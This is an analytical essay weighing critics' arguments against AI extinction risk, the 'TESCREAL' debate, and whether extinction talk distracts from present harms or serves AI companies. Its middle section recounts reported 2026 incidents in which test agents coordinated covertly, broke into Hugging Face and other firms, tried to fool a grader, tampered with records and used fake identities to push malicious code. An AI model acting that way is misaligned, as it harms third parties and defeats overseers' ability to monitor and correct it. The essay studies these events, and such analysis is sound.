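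R = H × E × V

R is the risk, H the probability of the hazard, E the value of what is exposed to it, and V how vulnerable that is. For a flood, H would be the yearly chance of the river overflowing, E the value of the houses nearby, and V the share of that value a flood would destroy. For extinction, E is every human life from some date onward, but Benthall thinks nobody has said clearly what the hazard is, and that "AI" is too imprecise to have a probability.

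Because E is so large, even a wild guess at H produces an alarming answer. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people gives 8,000 expected deaths, even without counting future generations. Homeland Security News Wire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* argues more generally that once a calculation includes extinction, almost any sacrifice to prevent it looks tolerable, though the severity of an outcome is little evidence of its probability.

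Guesses at H vary widely. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. His former colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance above 10% within ten years. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that researchers gave odds of 10%, 20% and sometimes far more for an AI catastrophe. But an earlier study of 89 forecasters with good track records and other experts put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). The philosopher Carissa Véliz told the paper that forecasts are guesses, and has written that they are "all over the place because we are clueless." Some, but not all, of the spread comes from people forecasting different events over different periods.

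Even if all of this is correct, I can't see how it shows that the risk is low rather than unmeasured. The engineers' own example supports that reading. In 1942 scientists on what became the Manhattan Project worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Before the Trinity test in 1945, Hans Bethe, Emil Konopinski and others calculated whether the reactions could release energy faster than the atmosphere would lose it, and found that they could not. They were entitled to call the risk low because they had done the physics. Nobody has an equivalent calculation for AI, as the critics themselves complain, so nobody is entitled to call its risk low.

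Safety engineering also puts the burden of proof on the developer. Chauncey Starr, the nuclear engineer whose methods Khlaaf and Myers West treat as a model, recommended limiting deaths from nuclear power to about 100 a year per million people. A 10% chance of extinction within ten years is equivalent to roughly 10,000 deaths a year per million, a hundred times Starr's limit. The 0.38% forecast, spread over the rest of the century, is equivalent to about 50, or half the limit. Both probabilities are guesses, and the comparison ignores what is lost when everyone dies at once. But an engineer who had two such estimates for a reactor, and didn't know which was closer to the truth, would not approve it.

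RAND, a research organization, has come closest to the kind of assessment the critics want. Its researchers examined whether AI could cause extinction through nuclear weapons, pathogens or deliberate changes to the climate. All three required human action, the Los Angeles Times reports, and anyone attempting one would face significant constraints. The researchers still wrote that extinction threats "cannot be ruled out." According to Gulf News' *A look at AI doomsday scenarios*, their reassurance about nuclear weapons depended on strict safeguards in command systems "at present" and might not hold if militaries built AI into the chain of decisions. The findings are some evidence that extinction would be difficult to bring about, but they don't establish a probability, and three scenarios can't cover everything a more capable system might do.

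People worried about misalignment can accept the critics' premise about testing. Cohen, Kolt and Bengio, writing with colleagues in *Science*, argue that governance should address the prospect of AI systems that nobody can test safely. Gebru and Torres start from much the same observation and ask why anyone is building AGI at all. Neither response treats the failure to measure the danger as reassuring. Tech Policy Press' *From Doomsday to Due Diligence* takes a middle position, treating AI safety as a new part of systems safety and extinction as a legitimate research topic, but not the most urgent reason for policy.

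### Where the goal of AGI came from

The paper by Gebru and Torres is better known for its history than for its point about testing. It is the source of the label "TESCREAL," an acronym for seven overlapping movements:

- transhumanism, which favors using technology to enhance human beings
- extropianism, an especially optimistic branch of transhumanism
- singularitarianism, which expects a sudden leap to superhuman machine intelligence
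- cosmism, which hopes to spread intelligence through the universe
- Rationalism, a largely online community devoted to better reasoning
- effective altruism, which tries to use evidence to do the most good
- longtermism, the concern for the far future that the DAIR reply attacked in 2023

DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle* argues that the values behind much of the drive for AGI are rooted in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, which tried to "improve" the population by controlling who had children. According to the paper, the movement's racism, ableism and other prejudices remain widespread among people building AGI. It argues that these people produce systems that harm marginalized groups and centralize power, and use the language of "safety" to avoid accountability.

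In *Whose Safety?*, Ahmed et al. (2026) follow Gebru and Torres in comparing these movements to religions that promise either utopia or apocalypse. They say that fear of the apocalypse drives members to build superintelligence first, and that the "humanity" these movements want to save leaves out Black and other marginalized people.

Some of this history is contested. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024), a paper on the assumptions behind AGI, criticises how people use the term, but also warns that sceptics, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating their target as more uniform than it is. In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Ozy Brennan questions whether the label is informative. The people it covers disagree about what to do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founding figure of Rationalism, co-wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which opposes building superhuman AI rather than encouraging people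 to build it first.

Even if the history is right in every detail, it doesn't show that misaligned AI is harmless. That conclusion also requires the premise that predictions from people with these intellectual ancestors are false, which nobody should accept. Francis Galton, who coined the word "eugenics", also helped invent the statistical idea of correlation, which works regardless of what he wanted it for.

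The origins of a claim matter more when we take it on trust. Most people who heard in September 2026 that AI had a 10% chance of killing everyone had no way to check the figure. Those who believed it did so because researchers at Anthropic had said it. Ball complains in Prospect that the press hardly looked into where these claims came from. If the people making them have spent years in the same small community, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears, because they may have learned the number from one another. That is a reason to discount the forecasts somewhat. It applies less to people outside the community, and Swoboda and colleagues note that the signatories of the 2023 extinction statement included politicians, academics and members of civil society groups. It doesn't apply to the five-step argument, which anyone can examine without trusting the people who made it.

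Gebru and Torres could fairly answer that they were mainly criticizing the goal of building AGI rather than predictions about it. They asked why that goal goes unquestioned, and history is relevant because it can show whose idea of a good future the builders have in mind and who had no part in choosing it. A reader might accept this and still think that AGI, if someone built it, could escape control. The critics also need the distinction between where a belief comes from and whether it is true. Gebru's distrust of AI companies may owe something to the way she left Google, but it could still be well founded.

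## Do the AI agents that broke into outside systems in 2026 refute them?

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, the company that Margaret Mitchell moved to after Google dismissed her. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to, and OpenAI took about a week to notice. The incident counts against the argument that software has no aims and so can't turn against people. But it also supports the critics' long-standing warnings about careless companies, because OpenAI had failed to act on several alarms.

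### What happened at Hugging Face

Most of what outsiders know comes from OpenAI's technical report and from METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), which two METR researchers wrote with a colleague from Redwood Research.

OpenAI was running a hacking test called ExploitGym. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and must use that flaw to obtain a "flag," a piece of data that proves it succeeded. Agents were told to use only the specified flaw and warned that any other method would fail. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model. OpenAI had switched off the safeguards that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do.

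Some of the tasks were probably impossible, though nobody had meant them to be. Of the 898 tasks, 198 have never been solved by any model, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass. OpenAI meant them to work in isolation, but on July 8 some of them found that they could leave messages in a software library they shared. By July 13, about 1,200 of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Of the 533 agents that had been using the message board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part.

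The agents got into Hugging Face on July 11, ran their own code on its production systems and copied four private code repositories. Early on July 12, a large share of them stopped running, probably because an outside process ended them, and Hugging Face locked out the rest on July 13. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and contacted Hugging Face the next day.

METR thinks the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's grader worked, so that they could fool it. An earlier account in Fortune (2026), from late July, said they had been looking for answers to the test and might not even have considered this cheating. But METR found that within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. They had also read the paper describing ExploitGym, and concluded from it that a grader would check their records and fail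 anyone who had obtained the flag the wrong way. OpenAI had never set up such a check, so the agents could have received a perfect score by submitting the flags they had calculated.

METR also found that the agents recognized the attack as unethical and outside their task. It bases words like "believed" and "realized" on the working notes these models produce before they act, and the words needn't mean that the agents felt anything.

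OpenAI gives a simpler motive, that the agents wanted to find solutions online. The two accounts overlap. METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time. It classified 97 as showing interest in the grader and 89 as also looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, but METR's staff did not have time to check these classifications carefully.

The investigation had other limits. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI, which chose the dates they could study and could remove any non-public information from their report. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, to read the transcripts. They could not rule out that it misled them. The finding about motive is therefore less certain than the break-in itself, which Hugging Face disclosed before OpenAI knew its agents were involved.

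### Other incidents

Hugging Face was one of several victims. Anthropic's agents broke into four companies and Meta's into one, according to The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers*. Anadolu Agency reported in July that the first three of Anthropic's cases happened during misconfigured tests, some as early as April. OpenAI later admitted that its agents had also taken over a German wiki.

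During the UK AI Security Institute's own security tests, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project, according to the institute's incident report, quoted in Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026). The agent researched the project's maintainers, invented several fake identities and used them to press a real maintainer to approve the code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent real people messages intended to make them run malicious code, which the institute said it had never seen before.

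In the cases METR saw, the agents that tampered with their own records were trying to fool an automated grader and showed no sign of trying to fool people, but the British case shows that this isn't always so.

### The case against the critics

The Nation's essay, published in September, argues that progressive critics of AI should have been among the first to raise the alarm, but that a surprisingly large number dismissed the reports as marketing. Gebru is one of its examples. When someone on X asked her to debunk a widely praised account of the Hugging Face attack, she replied that she hadn't spent decades on research "to talk about the Cookie Monster not being real." She later apologized for suggesting that the Cookie Monster wasn't real.

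Gebru's joke doesn't answer the question. The agents acted against their instructions for days and damaged a company that had nothing to do with the test, which is misalignment as the people she was mocking define it. She may have been objecting to the human-sounding language in the account rather than to the events, and one post is weak evidence of what she thinks about them. The essay's evidence about Bender is even weaker, because the remark it quotes, that doom talk is also hype, dates from 2023, before the break-ins.

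Bregman (2026) writes in *Yes, you should panic about AI* that he used to agree with critics who called AI "a con," but now thinks they have been wrong for a decade while the people who sounded mad have been right. This is some evidence about what AI can do, but much weaker evidence about extinction, because nobody can have a track record of predicting that.

The complaint also doesn't apply to every critic. Mitchell and Luccioni had already said that nobody should build fully autonomous agents. Anyone who followed their advice would not have left thousands of agents running for days with little supervision.

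### Is "rogue" the wrong word?

The most detailed version of the critics' reading comes from Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability*. They argue that a model's outputs reflect human decisions, not the intent of a machine, and that OpenAI's managers set both the goals and the limits. They prefer to speak of "AI model hazards," meaning ordinary failures of safeguards for which a company can be held accountable. Their evidence is a sequence of failures over 64 days:

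- On May 26 an OpenAI team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission, and shut nothing down.
- On June 27 a security alert led staff to another such message board. They decided that they didn't need to stop the test.
- On July 5 OpenAI found that agents had taken administrator control of the shared software library. It made some repairs and restarted the tests on July 7.
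- After confirming on July 20 that its agents were probably behind the attack, it took until July 23 to shut down the research models, and on July 29 found one version still running.

In its report, OpenAI confirms the first three and concedes that some signals could have triggered an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) and Boyan Milanov of AI Now interpreted the report much as Nguyen and colleagues did.

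Nguyen and colleagues mistakenly place the 1,200 agents and their 70,000 messages on the message board that OpenAI found in June. According to METR, OpenAI wiped that board on July 6, and the agents in the July tests built new ones on July 8. The correct order strengthens both the case against OpenAI, which knew what could happen when it restarted, and the case for misalignment risk, because the agents rebuilt the boards within about a day even though the company had tried to prevent it.

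Glyn Moody, who wrote the Techdirt article, also objects to "rogue". He calls it an unhelpful anthropomorphism that is great for clickbait and hides more important issues. His objection seems right, because "rogue" implies that the agents were once loyal and then changed sides, and nothing in the records suggests either. But Moody doesn't play down what happened, and much of his article describes the agents' conduct and the alarm among researchers.

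The word "misaligned" leaves open whether the system had a mind and who was at fault. OpenAI used it this way when it announced its findings, describing the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks."

Nguyen and colleagues are still right to watch how companies use the word "misalignment". In its report, OpenAI calls the attack "misaligned behavior in an outlier scenario" and blames a rare combination of events. But it also reports that agents left one another messages in May and took over internal systems in June, and that several kinds of cheating had become more common during training. These earlier signs suggest that the attack was not an outlier.

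### Can it be both negligence and misalignment?

The agents did not follow all of their instructions, though some writers think they simply did as they were told. Formosa Deportiva's *Your AI doomsday questions answered*, a set of replies to readers, says that the swarm was doing what it had been told to do, "pass a test." But OpenAI had told the agents to pass in a particular way, and they went to great lengths to hide that they hadn't.

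In a better version of this reading, some of the agents may have treated assignments from other agents as legitimate orders. They received these assignments once they found the message board, and OpenAI had trained its models to work together when given a tool for doing so. This would help explain why so many joined, but it can't explain why other agents started the board, and the system was still doing something OpenAI didn't want.

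Nguyen and colleagues also write that there is no evidence that the agents "could not be controlled." That is fair if it means that OpenAI could have stopped them, since shutting them down eventually worked. In tests after the attack, OpenAI found that the instructions and software it uses in its public coding product cut the tendency to break into outside systems to less than 1% of its earlier level. These are OpenAI's own preliminary results, but they support the view that better precautions would have helped a great deal. None of this shows that anyone was controlling the agents at the time. The people responsible didn't know what the agents were doing from July 8 to July 19, so the Los Angeles Times commentary's claim that the agents' handlers were in control throughout is hard to accept.

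The break-in at Hugging Face required both OpenAI's negligence and the agents' misbehavior. It wouldn't have happened if the agents had kept to their instructions, even with the same gaps in OpenAI's security, or if OpenAI had stopped the tests in June, even with the same behavior from the agents. Evidence of negligence therefore isn't evidence against misalignment.

The misalignment resulted partly from how OpenAI trained its models. In one training task, an agent had to recreate a program without seeing the original. It found a way to reach the original, copied it and received a reward, which made similar cheating more likely. OpenAI found that such cheating increased over the training runs that contributed to the attack. Alignment researchers had long warned that training could reinforce this kind of behavior.

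This makes it a little self-defeating to advise investigators to look at management's decisions instead of the model's behavior. Nguyen and colleagues fear that if investigators ask why the model did it, the company can present itself as the victim of something nobody can explain. They would rather investigators asked who restarted the tests on July 7. That is an excellent question, but an investigator who asked only about alarms and passwords would miss management's decisions about what to reward.

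### What the attack does to the critics' four reasons

The break-ins count most against the claim that AI systems have no aims. The agents plainly had aims in the sense that matters for safety, since they kept working towards a passing score for days and found another route when one was closed. Nothing in the incidents shows that they had wishes, and Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which is skeptical of doom forecasts, finds little evidence that they acted of their own volition.

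They also picked up some of the "instrumental goals" that the argument for extinction predicts. In METR's sample of 100 agents, 66 showed a broader interest in acquiring shared infrastructure or credentials. The evidence on self-preservation is more mixed. Some agents agreed to risky experiments that would probably end their own runs, so that others could learn how to cheat. Several of them had already concluded that their records would give them away, and one called its sacrifice "rational" because it had little left to gain. These agents seem to have valued staying switched on only roughly as far as it helped their own score or another agent's.

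The claim that language models are too weak to be dangerous also looks less plausible. The agents found previously unknown security flaws and organized hundreds of agents into teams. "Recombining text", whatever that amounts to, was enough to break into a real company. It is less clear that it would be enough to cause anything like extinction. Cal Newport, a computer scientist outside the critics' tradition, still doubts that agents built on language models can become superintelligent by themselves, because their abilities are too uneven. The attack illustrates this unevenness fairly well, since the same agents spent days trying to fool a grader that didn't exist, and METR never saw them find a general way to do it.

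The critics' complaint about testing still holds, and is arguably stronger. OpenAI was testing how dangerous its models were, and the tests themselves caused the damage. In November, WIRED published a feature in which experts from several fields described the dangers that worried them most. According to Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a Romanian account of the feature, Khlaaf warned that using current AI models to operate nuclear systems would introduce something extremely unsafe that could cause catastrophic failures.

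This is consistent with her doubts about extinction claims. A break-in at a software company is a reason to keep such models out of a reactor's control room, but it doesn't give the probability of extinction she is asking for. It is still evidence about some of the steps that could lead to extinction, such as agents breaking rules they appear to understand. Before 2026 a critic could call these steps speculation, but an incident report now documents them.

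The events of July do not refute the objection to the ideology behind AGI, because they could not show where an idea came from or whose interests it serves. But the objection matters less now, because people who distrust the community that worries about extinction no longer have to rely as much on its word. They can compare accounts from OpenAI, Hugging Face and a British government institute.

### How far this is from extinction

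Nobody is known to have died in any of these incidents. Ajeya Cotra, one of METR's investigators, wrote in a post quoted by The Nation that the Hugging Face attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover." This figure is hard to interpret because there is no agreed scale for measuring progress toward a takeover, and the second half may be much harder than the first. Even a takeover would not necessarily kill everyone.

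Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists what AI would still have to do much better: plan over long periods without help, hide its actions, evade oversight, gain access to real-world systems and resist being shut down. It also cites the judgment in the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that current systems could not cause humanity to lose control. That report came out before the July attack, so its judgment couldn't take the attack into account.

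The agents made some progress on most of this list. They coordinated for days, tampered with some of their records and escaped OpenAI's notice for more than a week. But OpenAI had left them a lot of freedom, and the tampering METR found was small in scale and easy to spot. The agents also did nothing in the physical world.

Evidence is scarcest on whether the agents would resist shutdown. Many agents stopped at once on July 12, including the most important organizers of the attack, and METR reports no attempt to prevent it. On July 13, some of the remaining agents noticed that their stolen passwords no longer worked. One decided to wait, and another reported the failure on the message board. Others resumed attacking OpenAI's own systems and obtained administrator access. METR's agreement with OpenAI did not cover what happened on those systems after July 13, or whether the agents would have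 done anything worse if they had needed to.

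## Does talk of extinction draw attention from present harms and serve AI companies?

Two months after the break-in at Hugging Face, Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic put warnings of extinction back in the headlines. Many critics replied, as they had in 2023, that such warnings distract from present harms and help AI companies. That reply combines three claims: that people who hear about extinction worry less about the harm AI already does, that the warnings bring in money by making the products sound powerful, and that companies use the warnings to get the regulation they want.

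A warning could attract investors without making people care less about biased hiring software, so each claim needs its own evidence. Experiments count against the first, at least for the general public. The second is plausible but unproven, and the companies' lobbying only partly fits the third.

### Do people worry less about present harms?

The best evidence comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists ran three online experiments in the first half of 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 of them in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to human existence. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style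 of the New York Times so that they would differ in subject but not in style.

Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how significant they would be. Reading about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If it had also distracted them, their ratings of present harms should have fallen. Those ratings changed as follows:

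| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Significant after correction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability (1 to 5) | February | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability (1 to 5) | June | +0.12 | No |
| Capability (1 to 10) | June | +0.14 | No |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | May | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood (1 to 10) | June | +0.07 | No |
| Impact (1 to 10) | May | −0.42 | Narrowly missed |
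| Impact (1 to 10) | June | +0.11 | No |

The correction matters because Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would look significant at the usual 5% level even if the headlines had no effect.

Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the distraction claim, and it didn't recur in June, when the sample was larger. The one clear effect was in the opposite direction. In the February experiment, people who had read about extinction thought AI *more* capable of causing present harms. Whatever they had read, participants still rated present harms as more likely than existential ones.

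But participants could give every danger a high rating, while a senator who thinks bias and extinction are both serious may still have time for only one hearing. The experiment also gave people extra headlines, whereas in a newspaper a story about extinction may replace one about faulty benefits software. Participants read only five headlines, which is very different from seeing months of coverage.

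Hoes herself claimed only that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" happening at the expense of attention to present problems, in comments to the University of Zurich. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, interprets the result similarly, as evidence against a simple distraction effect on individuals that does not settle what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

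Until recently, extinction may not have drawn much public attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and argued that campaigns about extinction had failed to mobilize the public for long. People became concerned more readily when the messages were about jobs, relationships or mental health.

### Policy and funding after the 2023 letters

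Swoboda and colleagues reject the distraction claim, relying partly on Grunewald's late 2023 review of what had happened to policy, funding and public interest since that spring's open letters. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the people who worry about extinction than to the critics.

President Biden's executive order on AI, issued that October, covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as more speculative dangers. Joy Buolamwini, who had tested face-analysis software with Gebru, called it "quite comprehensive." The British government's AI Safety Summit, held a few days later, is some evidence for the critics' view. Three of its four roundtables on risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, and only one with democracy, civil rights and fairness. The organizers said that other international bodies and national governments were already handling present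 harms.

The critics' organizations don't seem to have lost funding. The Ford Foundation gave DAIR $1 million for three years in 2021 and $1.1 million for two years in August 2023, raising its annual support from about $330,000 to $550,000. It also increased its support for Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League.

Grunewald then used Google search data to estimate whether interest in existential risk reduced interest in the critics and their subjects. For most topics he found no detectable effect. Interest in existential risk seemed to reduce searches about copyright somewhat and to increase searches for the Algorithmic Justice League by about as much. He admits his model probably leaves out other things that affect both kinds of search.

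The main weakness of this evidence is that ChatGPT had just raised interest in everything to do with AI. DAIR's funding might have grown even faster if nobody had mentioned extinction. Foundations also take months to decide on a grant, so the August money may be a poor measure of the letters' effect.

Neither Grunewald nor Hoes and Gilardi can show whether extinction warnings changed how legislators spent their time, which is probably what the critics care about most. Researchers can't count hearings that never took place, but they could compare committee schedules before and after a surge of extinction warnings, or ask legislators' staff what they had dropped. At least one group of legislators was aware of the problem. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* recounts that a House of Lords committee warned that exaggerated fears for human existence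 must not distract policymakers from more immediate dangers.

People can also lose protection from present harms for reasons unrelated to extinction. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025. He calls superintelligence a hoax, so fear of it is very unlikely to have been his reason.

### Does fear of AI help to sell it?

In *The AGI Mythology*, the AI Now Institute argues that extinction warnings advertise the systems they condemn. It calls this a "Streisand effect," after the singer Barbra Streisand, whose attempt to suppress a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. The institute argues that the warnings make flawed systems seem all-powerful, which encourages people to adopt them and strengthens the companies the warnings were supposed to restrain.

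Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026) applies this argument to investment, saying that a machine able to destroy humanity sounds worth a large share of society's resources. Serazio (2026) makes the argument more carefully in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*. He accepts that the danger may be real and that the people warning about it may be sincere. But he thinks even sincere warnings help companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations, because those companies need the public to believe their product is extraordinarily powerful.

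This would give companies power because investors believe that their machines will work. Companies can spend the investors' money on data centers and political influence even if the machines turn out to be unreliable. In the easy-alignment argument, by contrast, companies become powerful because their machines do work and obey.

Swoboda and colleagues find no evidence that extinction talk increases investment. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion in 2023, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since its success could have caused both the investment and the fear. They add that more investment needn't distract from present harms, because some of it could pay for work on them. The ChatGPT explanation is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the warnings started the boom, but the warnings could still have made it bigger.

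Serazio's own study of more than seventy television commercials for AI is slight evidence against the hype claim as it applies to ordinary buyers. He found themes of empowerment and efficiency. The commercials promoted AI for organizing book clubs and helping to write a child's fan letter. If companies thought danger sold subscriptions, one might expect the commercials to hint at it.

Warnings about extinction evidently didn't scare investors away from Anthropic. In November 2026, just after its own staff had spent weeks in the news giving such warnings, the company raised $93.5 billion in the largest sale of shares to the public on record. The Korea Times' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) reported that the company was worth about 40 times its sales over the past year.

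But that doesn't show that the warnings attracted them. Anthropic's shares fell by about a tenth the next day. The investors and analysts quoted in the press talked about high valuations and whether spending on AI would pay off, as Business Standard's *Anthropic shares tumble after record IPO as AI trade faces reality check* also found. None of them mentioned the risk of extinction as a reason to buy or sell.

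In September, Big Technology had argued that the warnings would be terrible marketing, because they could lead to hearings and pauses just when the companies needed to grow quickly. A record sale two months later suggests that Big Technology overestimated the damage, at least in the short run. Still, fear of political obstacles to data centers was one of the pressures on AI shares that November.

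Extinction warnings probably weren't the main source of those obstacles. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a count of at least 75 data center projects, worth roughly $130 billion, that local opposition blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. In a later survey, 77% of people said they were worried about electricity prices. Coxon's warning may have added to this opposition, but it didn't create it.

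A better test would look at how AI companies' share prices and orders changed just after an unexpected warning. Coxon's resignation would be a useful case, although neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares at the time. Even if there were a clear rise, researchers would still need to check how long it lasted.

### What the companies wanted from the law

Critics say extinction talk could help companies shape regulation in several ways. A 2023 *Nature* editorial, which Swoboda and colleagues discuss, said such talk lets a narrow group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Others fear that politicians will write laws for imaginary future systems and leave today's products alone.

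Swoboda and colleagues think these claims are largely unsupported as well:

- Executives are prominent, but they were prominent before anyone discussed extinction. Executives in the tobacco and energy industries dominated policy debates by playing *down* the dangers of their products.
- Companies don't consistently steer discussion toward the future. When Google's image generator produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures in 2024, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and took the feature offline.
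- Politicians still legislate about the present. In 2024 Gavin Newsom, California's governor, signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content, but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models.

The first reply is weaker than it looks, because AI companies could gain influence by a different method from tobacco companies, and executives who were already powerful could use extinction warnings to become more so. Newsom's veto is better evidence. He said the bill might burden the state's AI companies, and OpenAI had opposed it. That opposition would be surprising if OpenAI had been using talk of extinction to get the laws it wanted.

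The most direct test is to compare what companies say in public with what they ask officials for. In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told the US Senate that the government should license the most powerful models. A month later Time reported, citing documents it had obtained, that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The company had argued that GPT-3, an earlier model, was not in itself a high-risk system. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the Trump administration to shield AI companies from state laws, arguing in part that those laws would help China catch up.

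This record is good reason to distrust OpenAI's public calls for regulation. But it doesn't fit the capture claim very well, because the company asked for lighter rules by saying that its model was safe enough or that China was close behind, and neither argument relies on a risk of extinction.

AI Now suggests a less direct connection. If AI is powerful enough to endanger everyone, the argument goes, the United States must keep it from China, and helping American companies becomes a matter of national security. The institute thinks this reasoning has already contributed to stricter export controls. That may be right, but the two countries were rivals long before most officials had heard of misalignment, and they could easily race over AI without believing it might kill everyone.

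In September 2026 the companies changed their public position again. Altman said that OpenAI would welcome a federal framework with consistent safety requirements, according to the Free Press Journal, and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, urged companies to pace their development. By the end of the month several companies had signed the voluntary standards that Gebru described as regulatory capture. Her description is understandable, since the companies had agreed to regulate themselves after weeks of warnings about human extinction. But Trump had already said that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong president, and his administration had its own reasons to prefer voluntary rules, since it thinks the danger is a hoax.

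Gebru also complained that month that politicians were responding to press releases instead of consulting experts such as mathematicians. MDZ's *Por qué el discurso apocalíptico de la IA* reports her view that the time between a technical announcement and a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders keeps getting shorter, and that the laws are badly drafted as a result. Haste may well produce bad laws, but Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, which seems unlikely to serve the companies.

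### The resignation of September 2026

Others had given similar warnings before Coxon. Lichtenberg compares Coxon's with the 2024 post in which Jan Leike, on leaving OpenAI, complained that safety had taken second place to "shiny products." Leike's post got 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma, who left Anthropic in February 2026, reached about a million people with a warning that "the world is in peril," while Coxon's post passed 115 million.

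The larger audience doesn't make his warning more credible. Lichtenberg suggests the timing was right because the public had already turned against data centers. He also describes an "availability cascade," in which a claim seems more plausible each time people see others repeat it. This can happen as easily with a true claim as with a false one.

Coxon insisted that his post was "not a marketing stunt." He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had resigned two months before he would have received any Anthropic shares, so he had nothing to gain from a higher valuation. That makes it hard to believe he was trying to promote Anthropic. He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer, but he accused that company of gambling with people's lives too. None of this answers Serazio, who thinks a warning can help a company whatever the speaker's motives.

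Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, has a different reply to the charge that talk of extinction is marketing. He says AI companies discourage their employees from talking about extinction, mostly through social pressure and sometimes by withholding permission, especially at Anthropic. When the research group Palisade published interviews about the danger, most of the interviewees had already left their companies. If the companies wanted to spread the message, he argues, they wouldn't silence the employees most eager to deliver it, and those employees wouldn't have to resign.

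His argument counts against a coordinated campaign but isn't conclusive. Companies often control what employees say about heavily advertised products, so a company might want its chief executive to talk about danger and everyone else to keep quiet. Employees were also far from silent. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had signed a letter in July asking the US government to support ways of deliberately pacing development, and three of Coxon's former colleagues publicly backed him.

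What those colleagues said is better evidence that the warnings aren't marketing than the fact that they were allowed to say it. Evan Hubinger, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, said that the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligent systems. A company might advertise its product as dangerously powerful, but it would be unlikely to add that it doesn't know how to control the product.

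The effect on public attention looks much like what Hoes and Gilardi would have predicted. Polling figures from David Shor, quoted by Mowshowitz, show that concern about AI rose as much in one week as in the whole previous year. In the same figures, 80% of voters thought AI was likely to cause widespread job losses within ten years, and 64% thought it likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. Worry about extinction evidently hadn't displaced worry about jobs. But AI ranked only 22nd of 39 issues, so neither was a top concern for most voters.

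It is less clear whether talk of extinction draws legislators' attention from present harms. When one member of Congress arranged to meet Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, about five others joined the meeting. A Senate subcommittee then held a hearing on "rogue AI," with witnesses from METR and other groups that study loss of control. Legislators might otherwise have spent some of that time on discrimination or surveillance. But according to one observer, all the senators at the hearing wanted AI developers to face much stricter liability when their systems do harm, which the critics have demanded since 2023.

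In Prospect, Bender objected to "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle," in which people from the industry, whether enthusiastic or terrified, count as experts and everyone else counts as a sceptic. Surveys of public concern can't test this, but it does seem true of much of the coverage, since reporters treated working at an AI company as a qualification for predicting human extinction. Coxon could speak with authority about what people at OpenAI and Anthropic believe, and Gary Marcus, a scientist and frequent critic of the industry, suggested treating him as a source on that. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) thought the predictions themselves were mostly speculation.

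### Other people who dismiss the warnings

Others besides the critics dismissed Coxon. Trump compared fears of AI "destroying Humanity" to claims of Russian election interference. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to armies and police forces, called the panic unfounded. He blamed effective altruism, one of the seven movements in Gebru and Torres' acronym, and accused its followers of trying to take control of AI away from ordinary Americans.

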